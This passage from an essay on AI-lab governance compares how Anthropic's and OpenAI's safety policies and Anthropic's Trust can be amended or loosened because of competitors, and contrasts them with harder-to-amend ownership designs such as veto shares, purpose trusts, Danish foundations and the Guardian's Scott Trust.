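| METR's proposal, 2023 | Yes, but changes shouldn't be rushed or opaque | Yes, once other options have run out | That it is using the clause and its work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Board decides after consulting the Trust | Only in an extreme emergency | New text in advance; the case for emergency loosening, as far as possible |
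| Anthropic, 2024 | Same | Yes | New text in advance, with a change log; the overall risk, if it lowers safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Same | Largely reversed: some duties to delay apply only if rivals are behind or careful | New text by the day it takes effect, with a change log; a comparison with rivals, if the case depends on one |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Used in 2025 and again in 2026 | Yes, with four conditions | That it is making an adjustment |

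A competitor clause is much better evidence than a general right to amend that the drafters foresaw the company backing out of its commitments. A company can include a general right to amend out of habit, and might use it only to make its rules stricter. To write a competitor clause, drafters have to imagine a rival going ahead and decide what to do about it, and the clause can only loosen the rules.

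It is weaker evidence that they expected to use the exit. Suppose half of all drafters who expect to loosen a rule because of rivals would include such a clause, against a fifth of those who expect the rule to hold. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 71%, compared with 51% for the ordinary amendment clause in the earlier example. (These inputs are illustrative too.)

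That estimate applies to the people who wrote Anthropic's 2024 version. The 2023 version suggests that its drafters did not expect to loosen the rule because of rivals. Although Anthropic had worked closely with METR, which was about to recommend a much broader exit, it chose a narrow one and explicitly rejected rivals' models as an excuse. If 10% of drafters who expected to loosen the rule because of rivals would have made these choices, compared with 30% of those who expected it to hold, the probability that the 2023 drafters expected to loosen it falls from 50% to 25%. Anthropic's expectations about competition therefore probably changed between September 2023 and October 2024, well before it dropped the promise to pause.

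### Fast-moving science

Anthropic's best defense is that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write a permanent policy. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and put off defining level 4 because its guesses would probably be wrong. Some of the early rules did turn out badly. Anthropic had designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power. A year later it admitted that it couldn't measure that margin with confidence. It also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If Anthropic couldn't have amended its policy, it would have had to keep following rules it knew were poor.

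Rigid rules can also distort judgment. If finding that a model is dangerous would force a company to stop work for a year, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. A policy with milder consequences might produce more honest risk reports.

These are good arguments for numbered versions and regular updates, but they are less persuasive as a defense of the February 2026 change, because Anthropic's main stated reason concerned its competitors, not new scientific findings. METR had described the same problem in September 2023, and that month Anthropic had considered rivals' models and decided they were no excuse. A company can also update its tests every few months while making it harder to lower its standards than to raise them.

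Outsiders may struggle to tell a scientific correction from a convenient one. Anthropic's firmest remaining duties to delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which it defines by how far AI could automate AI research. It has revised that definition twice since February. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy updates page in April that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. But both times it chose the reading that is harder to meet, so its duty to delay will probably begin later.

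### Laws on published frameworks

The largest developers can no longer choose whether to publish a safety framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, describes the voluntary policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 doesn't stop a large developer from weakening its framework, but the developer must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

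This duty applies to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its main safety policy. Anthropic writes that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company under commercial pressure could drop these extra practices most easily, and it might not have to explain the change to the state. A regulator could argue that the two documents are too closely connected to treat separately.

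A duty to justify changes would have made little difference in February 2026, because Anthropic announced the rewrite, gave its reasons and kept the old versions online. Such a duty could have mattered in October 2024, when the company added an exception concerning rivals in a footnote and left it out of the change log.

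## Designs that are harder to amend

Anthropic gave stockholders a way to override its Trust, and OpenAI's founders let a simple majority of directors rewrite the nonprofit's purpose. These choices are good evidence of what the founders expected only if they could have chosen stricter rules. Other organizations have given an outside foundation a veto, put their voting stock in a trust that investors can't overrule, accepted a regulator's control over their purpose, or signed contracts that outsiders can enforce.

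### A veto share held by an outside foundation

British governments privatized many state companies in the 1980s and kept "golden shares" in some of them, which carried special veto rights. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, adapted the idea for small companies to prevent future owners from selling them or running them purely for profit. In the model described in its guidebook for lawyers, *Steward-ownership* (2021), a company splits its stock into voting shares with no right to profits, for people who work in the business, and profit shares with no votes, for investors. It writes this split into its articles of association, the European counterpart of a certificate of incorporation. It then gives the foundation a share with 1% of the votes or less and a veto over changing those articles, issuing new classes of shares or selling the company. The foundation has no say in daily business.

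Sharetribe, a Finnish company that makes software for online marketplaces, adopted this design in 2018. It sold investor shares for €20 each and agreed to spend 40% of its annual profits buying them back at €100. Investors can receive at most five times their original stake, which is a return of about 17% a year if they wait ten years.

The foundation's own rules require it to veto anything that would undermine the structure. That is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement, where the trustees could agree to a change they liked. But those rules can be changed too. According to the Purpose Foundation, amending its articles requires the consent of an Entrepreneurs' Council, whose members represent the companies in which it holds veto shares. The companies can therefore block any tightening of the rules, and a sympathetic foundation board could loosen them with the companies' consent, though supervision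 by Swiss regulators makes loosening less likely. Greaterthan, another company with a veto share, describes its commitment in *Constitution & Governance* as one that "cannot be changed", which is a slight exaggeration.

Sharetribe's veto share protects who controls the company and where its profits go. An AI lab would also want to protect a mission, as the Dutch chocolate company Tony's Chocolonely did with its mission to end illegal labor in the cocoa supply chain. The law firm Bates Wells explains that three "Mission Guardians" oversee a foundation that can veto changes to the mission clauses in Tony's articles.

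The same design works under Delaware law. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2023) describes a Delaware public benefit corporation in which managers have all the votes, investors have all the economic rights, and an independent foundation can veto critical decisions. Anthropic was already a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it would not have needed to change its legal form to adopt this design.

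### Purpose trusts without an investor override

Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the clothing company Patagonia in September 2022. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2% of the total, and a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective received the other 98%, which has no votes. Chouinard (2022) writes in *Earth is now our only shareholder* that the trust must approve any change to the company's charter, including its purpose and its promise to donate 1% of sales. Patagonia calls the arrangement an "irrevocable commitment". The company had last reworded its purpose in 2018, only four years before the trust gained this veto.

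Patagonia has no outside investors who could override its trust, but it is much less clear whether the family can. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022) announced that the Chouinards would guide the trust and keep their seats on the company's board. In *Patagonia Purpose Trusts*, the law professor Susan Gary notes that outsiders don't know who sits on the committee that directs the trustee. That committee may matter a lot, because in the typical purpose trust that the Purpose Foundation's guidebook describes, a similar committee can amend the trust agreement, though it has less freedom to change the purpose. Patagonia hasn't published the equivalent rule for its own trust, so its critics, like Anthropic's in 2023, have a public promise of durability but no amendment clause to read.

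In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, set up a Delaware purpose trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) explained the design to business lawyers in *Independence With a Purpose*. The Oversight Board (2023) has posted the trust agreement. It lets the individual trustees amend its terms as far as they think the trust's purpose requires, but only if Meta and the corporate trustee consent. This rule gives Meta a veto but doesn't let it impose changes.

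The parties amended the Oversight Board's trust agreement three times in its first year, in February, March and October 2020, under a rule that required the trustees' consent. That weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for its override, which was that an experimental structure would need correcting. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a single trust company initially served as both the individual and the corporate trustee, so consent was easy to get. The trust also doesn't elect Meta's directors, so a stubborn trustee could do much less damage there than at Anthropic.

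### Danish foundations and the regulator's consent

Founders of large Danish companies have often left control to a foundation. The best-known examples are the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) explains that the founder must give up the assets irrevocably, that the board governs independently of the founder, and that nobody outside the foundation can own it.

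Under the Danish Act on Commercial Foundations (Retsinformation, 2025), a foundation's board proposes changes to its articles, and the foundation authority decides whether to permit them. If a change affects the foundation's purpose or the distribution of its money, a second agency, the Civilstyrelsen, must also consent. These rules apply even if the articles give the board or anyone else the right to amend them, so a Danish founder who wrote an override clause would still need the authorities' permission to use it.

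The Act also restricts some ways of bypassing the articles. The board needs permission for any extraordinary step that might leave the foundation unable to follow its articles or to survive. It also needs consent from both agencies to dissolve the foundation, unless the founder set the foundation up for a fixed period, in which case the board can decide alone.

Danish law lets the authority change a provision that is unworkable or has proved clearly unsuitable, but the authority must first negotiate with the board and get the Civilstyrelsen's consent. This is also an override, but the officials who can use it don't profit from doing so.

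These rules protect the foundation's articles, not the articles of the company it controls. If a foundation's stated purpose were only to own a brewery and fund science, its board could change how the brewery did business without anyone's permission. To protect a safety mission in the same way, an AI lab's founders would have to write it into the foundation's own purpose.

### The Guardian's Scott Trust

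The Scott Trust, in one legal form or another, has owned the British newspaper the Guardian for 90 years. John Scott, the paper's owner, put all his shares into a trust in 1936, after his father and brother died in quick succession and the family faced heavy inheritance taxes. Forgan (2011), the trust's chair, describes its history in *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE*. The deed required the company to carry on "as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before. This is still the only instruction the trust gives a new editor, and it leaves editors plenty of room to adapt as times change.

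The trust has changed its legal form twice. The trustees dissolved and re-formed it in 1948, and since then they have chosen their own successors. In 2008 they moved its shares to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, and wound up the old trust. *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008) quotes a statement in which they explained that a non-charitable trust has a "finite lifespan" under British law, while a company can last indefinitely. They also worried that a future change in inheritance tax could threaten the paper. To preserve John Scott's purpose, the trustees had to abandon the legal form he had chosen.

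The new company can't pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to an organization with a similar purpose. Forgan told a public inquiry that the company's core purpose "cannot be altered or amended", which is stricter on its face than anything at Anthropic or OpenAI. The claim may not be quite true, because Britain's Companies Act 2006 generally lets a company's members change even an entrenched article if they all agree, and the members here were the trustees themselves. But unanimity is hard to reach in a group of about ten people, especially when each new director needs the support of 75% of the existing ones.

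The purpose has survived so far. The Scott Trust (2023) still describes its job as securing the Guardian's independence "in perpetuity". The Observer, a Sunday newspaper that the Guardian's parent company bought in 1993, had most of the same protections but no promise of perpetuity, so the group was allowed to sell it. It did so in 2025, to Tortoise Media, despite strikes by the paper's journalists. This suggests that the promise may have helped protect the Guardian, though this is only one pair of newspapers and the Guardian was always the more important of the two.

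### Contracts that outsiders can enforce

A company can also promise an outsider that it won't change a rule. OpenAI has such an agreement with California's attorney general, which neither side can end alone. The Purpose Foundation's guidebook recommends articles of association over shareholder agreements, because in some countries the law limits how long such agreements last, and a court may award only damages if someone breaks them. Damages are a poor remedy for a broken safety promise, because nobody can say what a skipped test was worth. US courts can order a party to keep its promise when money wouldn't be enough, but someone still has to sue, and a future attorney general may have other priorities.

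| Design | Case | Who must agree to change the protected terms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto share | Sharetribe | The voting shareholders and the Purpose Foundation | The foundation can amend its own rules if the companies it oversees consent |
| Purpose trust | Patagonia | The trust, for changes to the company's charter | The rule for amending the trust agreement is unpublished |
| Purpose trust | Oversight Board | The individual trustees, the corporate trustee and Meta | The trust doesn't control Meta |
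| Regulated foundation | Danish commercial foundations | The foundation's board and two public agencies | The company it owns can change its own business |
| Locked company articles | The Scott Trust Limited | Nobody, according to the trust | All the shareholders acting together may be able to change them |
| Contract with the state | OpenAI and California | Both parties | The state may choose not to enforce it |

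### How long foundation-owned companies last

Advocates argue that these designs are good for business as well as for the mission. The Purpose Foundation's guidebook cites studies by Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist, and his co-authors for the claim that steward-owned companies are six times more likely than conventional ones to survive forty years. It doesn't give the survival rates behind the ratio. Since no survival rate can exceed 100%, a sixfold difference means that at most one in six of the conventional companies survived.

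Part of a gap like this can come from counting acquired companies as non-survivors. Companies often disappear because somebody buys them, and a foundation that refuses to sell prevents that. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind. Of the conventional ones, 30 go bankrupt, 60 sell themselves to a competitor and 10 remain. Of the foundation-owned ones, 30 go bankrupt, 10 sell and 60 remain. The foundation-owned companies are six times more likely to survive, although both groups go bankrupt equally often. The difference matters if the aim is to protect a mission from a buyer, but it isn't evidence that the foundation-owned companies are better run.

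Founders also choose which companies to give to a foundation. A brewer who has had forty profitable years is more likely to donate his company than one about to go bankrupt, so foundations may start with stronger companies. A company's survival also doesn't show that it kept its mission, and measuring how long constitutions last has the same problem.

The Danish record is more useful on whether foundation control deters investors, and it shows that they will put large sums into a company they can't take over. According to the guidebook, foundation-owned companies make up 60% of the Danish stock exchange, where they list shares with limited or no voting rights. Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable listed company in 2023 while controlled by a foundation.

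But companies like Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk had been selling products for decades before they needed capital on that scale. An AI lab needs billions of dollars for computing power before it has reliable profits, and it needs more every year. Most companies with a veto share are much smaller, and Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* calls steward-ownership a "niche phenomenon". Sharetribe's terms would be especially hard to sell to the investors who fund new AI companies. If a venture fund expects one investment in ten to succeed and the rest to return nothing, it would get back only half its money under a fivefold cap. But the cap and the veto are separate terms, so a lab could have adopted the veto and left its investors' profits alone, much as Anthropic did with its Trust.

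### What strict entrenchment costs

The strongest objection to an unremovable guardian is that guardians make mistakes. If a board of trustees has a 2% chance each year of becoming reckless, incompetent or beholden to someone, the chance that this happens at least once in 25 years is about 40%. Stockholders with an override could fix the problem, but they could also use it against trustees who were right, and in 2023 founders had little evidence of which use was more likely.

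Capture can also happen quietly. At Patagonia, the people most likely to disagree with the trust are the company's directors, and the Chouinard family has a role in both bodies. *Patagonia “Exits to Climate”*, a skeptical commentary, raises the question of who could enforce the trust's purpose if its trustees lost focus or integrity. Gary's answer for purpose trusts in general is a trust enforcer, whose job is to hold the trustee to the purpose, but that safeguard depends on whoever picks the enforcer. Barrett (2022) fairly counters that the family gave up about $100 million a year, and people planning to exploit a structure don't usually begin by giving away the money. According to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, the company had passed $180 million to the Holdfast Collective by November 2025, which is well below the projected $100 million a year but still a large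 sum.

A more ordinary problem is that drafting mistakes become harder to fix. The Scott Trust's founders wanted permanence but used a legal form that would eventually expire. Their successors could fix this because the trust's terms allowed them to move the shares and wind it up. If the deed had been unchangeable, they might have had to let the trust expire. Denmark has also found some of its rules too rigid. Plesner's *Proposal to modernise the Danish Foundations Act and enhance supervision*, a law firm's summary, describes an official committee's proposal to relax the strict amendment rules for non-commercial foundations when a change is in the foundation's best interest.

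An AI lab would run into this problem sooner than a newspaper. "Editorial independence" meant roughly the same thing in 1936 and 2008, whereas Anthropic rewrote its definition of a dangerous model several times in three years. A sensible lock would therefore cover the broad purpose and the guardian's power to appoint directors, but leave technical rules open to amendment. Drafters can also write narrow exceptions in advance. The Purpose Foundation's guidebook suggests letting a purpose trust sell the company if it is about to go bankrupt and has made every reasonable effort to recover.

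Investors may also stay away. Thomas argues that companies with a public mission struggle to grow mainly because managers and investors don't trust each other to pursue both profit and purpose. A veto for an independent foundation reassures people who care about the mission, but it does less for an investor who fears that managers will neglect profits. It also takes away one remedy, selling the company to someone else.

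### Could AI labs have raised money on stricter terms?

AI labs could in some circumstances have adopted designs that are harder to amend, because investors accepted strict terms more than once. OpenAI raised billions of dollars while a nonprofit board could ignore its investors' wishes. Amazon's and Google's early shares in Anthropic probably had no votes, in which case those companies invested without any part in the override. In 2026 the public bought Anthropic shares that carry almost no influence. Outside AI, shareholders of the chocolate company Tony's unanimously backed its veto share, according to Bates Wells, although people who invest in a company with a mission against illegal labor probably already care about that mission.

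In 2024, OpenAI's investors made their money conditional on a more conventional structure without profit caps. Anthropic's public investors gave up control mostly to founders who own billions of dollars of the same stock, which is different from accepting control by trustees with no financial stake. Amazon and Google had other ways to protect themselves, including contracts to supply computing power. Anthropic could also dictate terms much more easily in 2026 than in 2023, when it was a young company with an untested Trust.

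A stricter rule is probably best seen as something founders pay for in equity. Suppose a lab wants to raise $500 million. At a valuation of $5 billion, including the new money, it gives up 10% of the company. If investors dislike a trust they can't override and value the company at $4 billion instead, the same money costs 12.5%. Founders who refuse to give up the extra 2.5 percentage points have shown that permanence wasn't worth that much to them, but they might still expect the Trust to last.

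No public evidence shows what price Anthropic's investors would have asked in 2023 to accept a trust without an override, or whether anyone proposed one. The company could probably have found some investors on those terms, but it is much less certain that it could have found enough of them in time to keep up with OpenAI.

### What rejecting a stricter design shows

If investors would have insisted on an override anyway, its presence is no evidence of what the founders expected. It is evidence if the founders could have set up a trust without an override on acceptable terms and chose not to.

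The earlier worked example assumed that the founders had a free choice. It supposed that 40% of those who expected revision would include an override, against 20% of those who meant the Trust to last, for a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that they could have refused. In the other half of cases all founders include an override, so the figures become

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%

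0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60%

and the ratio falls to 70/60, or about 1.17. The last column below combines this ratio with the earlier ones for the ordinary amendment clause (1.04), the rising threshold (0.4) and the Trust's surviving board majority in 2026 (0.63).

| Chance that a trust without an override was feasible | Likelihood ratio for the override | Probability that the founders expected revision |
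|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 34% |
| 75% | 1.38 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.17 | 23% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 21% |

Even a 25% chance that investors would have insisted removes more than half of the override's effect on the final probability, though these numbers are as rough as the earlier ones.

OpenAI's founders had more freedom in 2015 because they had no investors to satisfy. They could have required a unanimous board, or another charity's consent, to change the nonprofit's purpose. Their published emails contain no sign that anyone suggested it. Rejecting such a restriction would have been evidence about their plans, but they may never have considered one, so its absence is weak evidence. The difficulty of amending Danish foundations is also weak evidence of what their founders intended, because the law imposes it. A founder who privately expected to revise everything would have ended up with the same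 rule.

Anthropic's safety policy is a better test. In 2023 the company could have required the Trust's consent to any weakening of the policy, probably without needing investors' approval. The drafters had clearly thought about the Trust's role, since they gave it a right to be consulted. They may have hesitated to give a veto to trustees who had not yet elected any directors. That reason was much weaker by 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and still gave the Trust only a right to be consulted on amendments.
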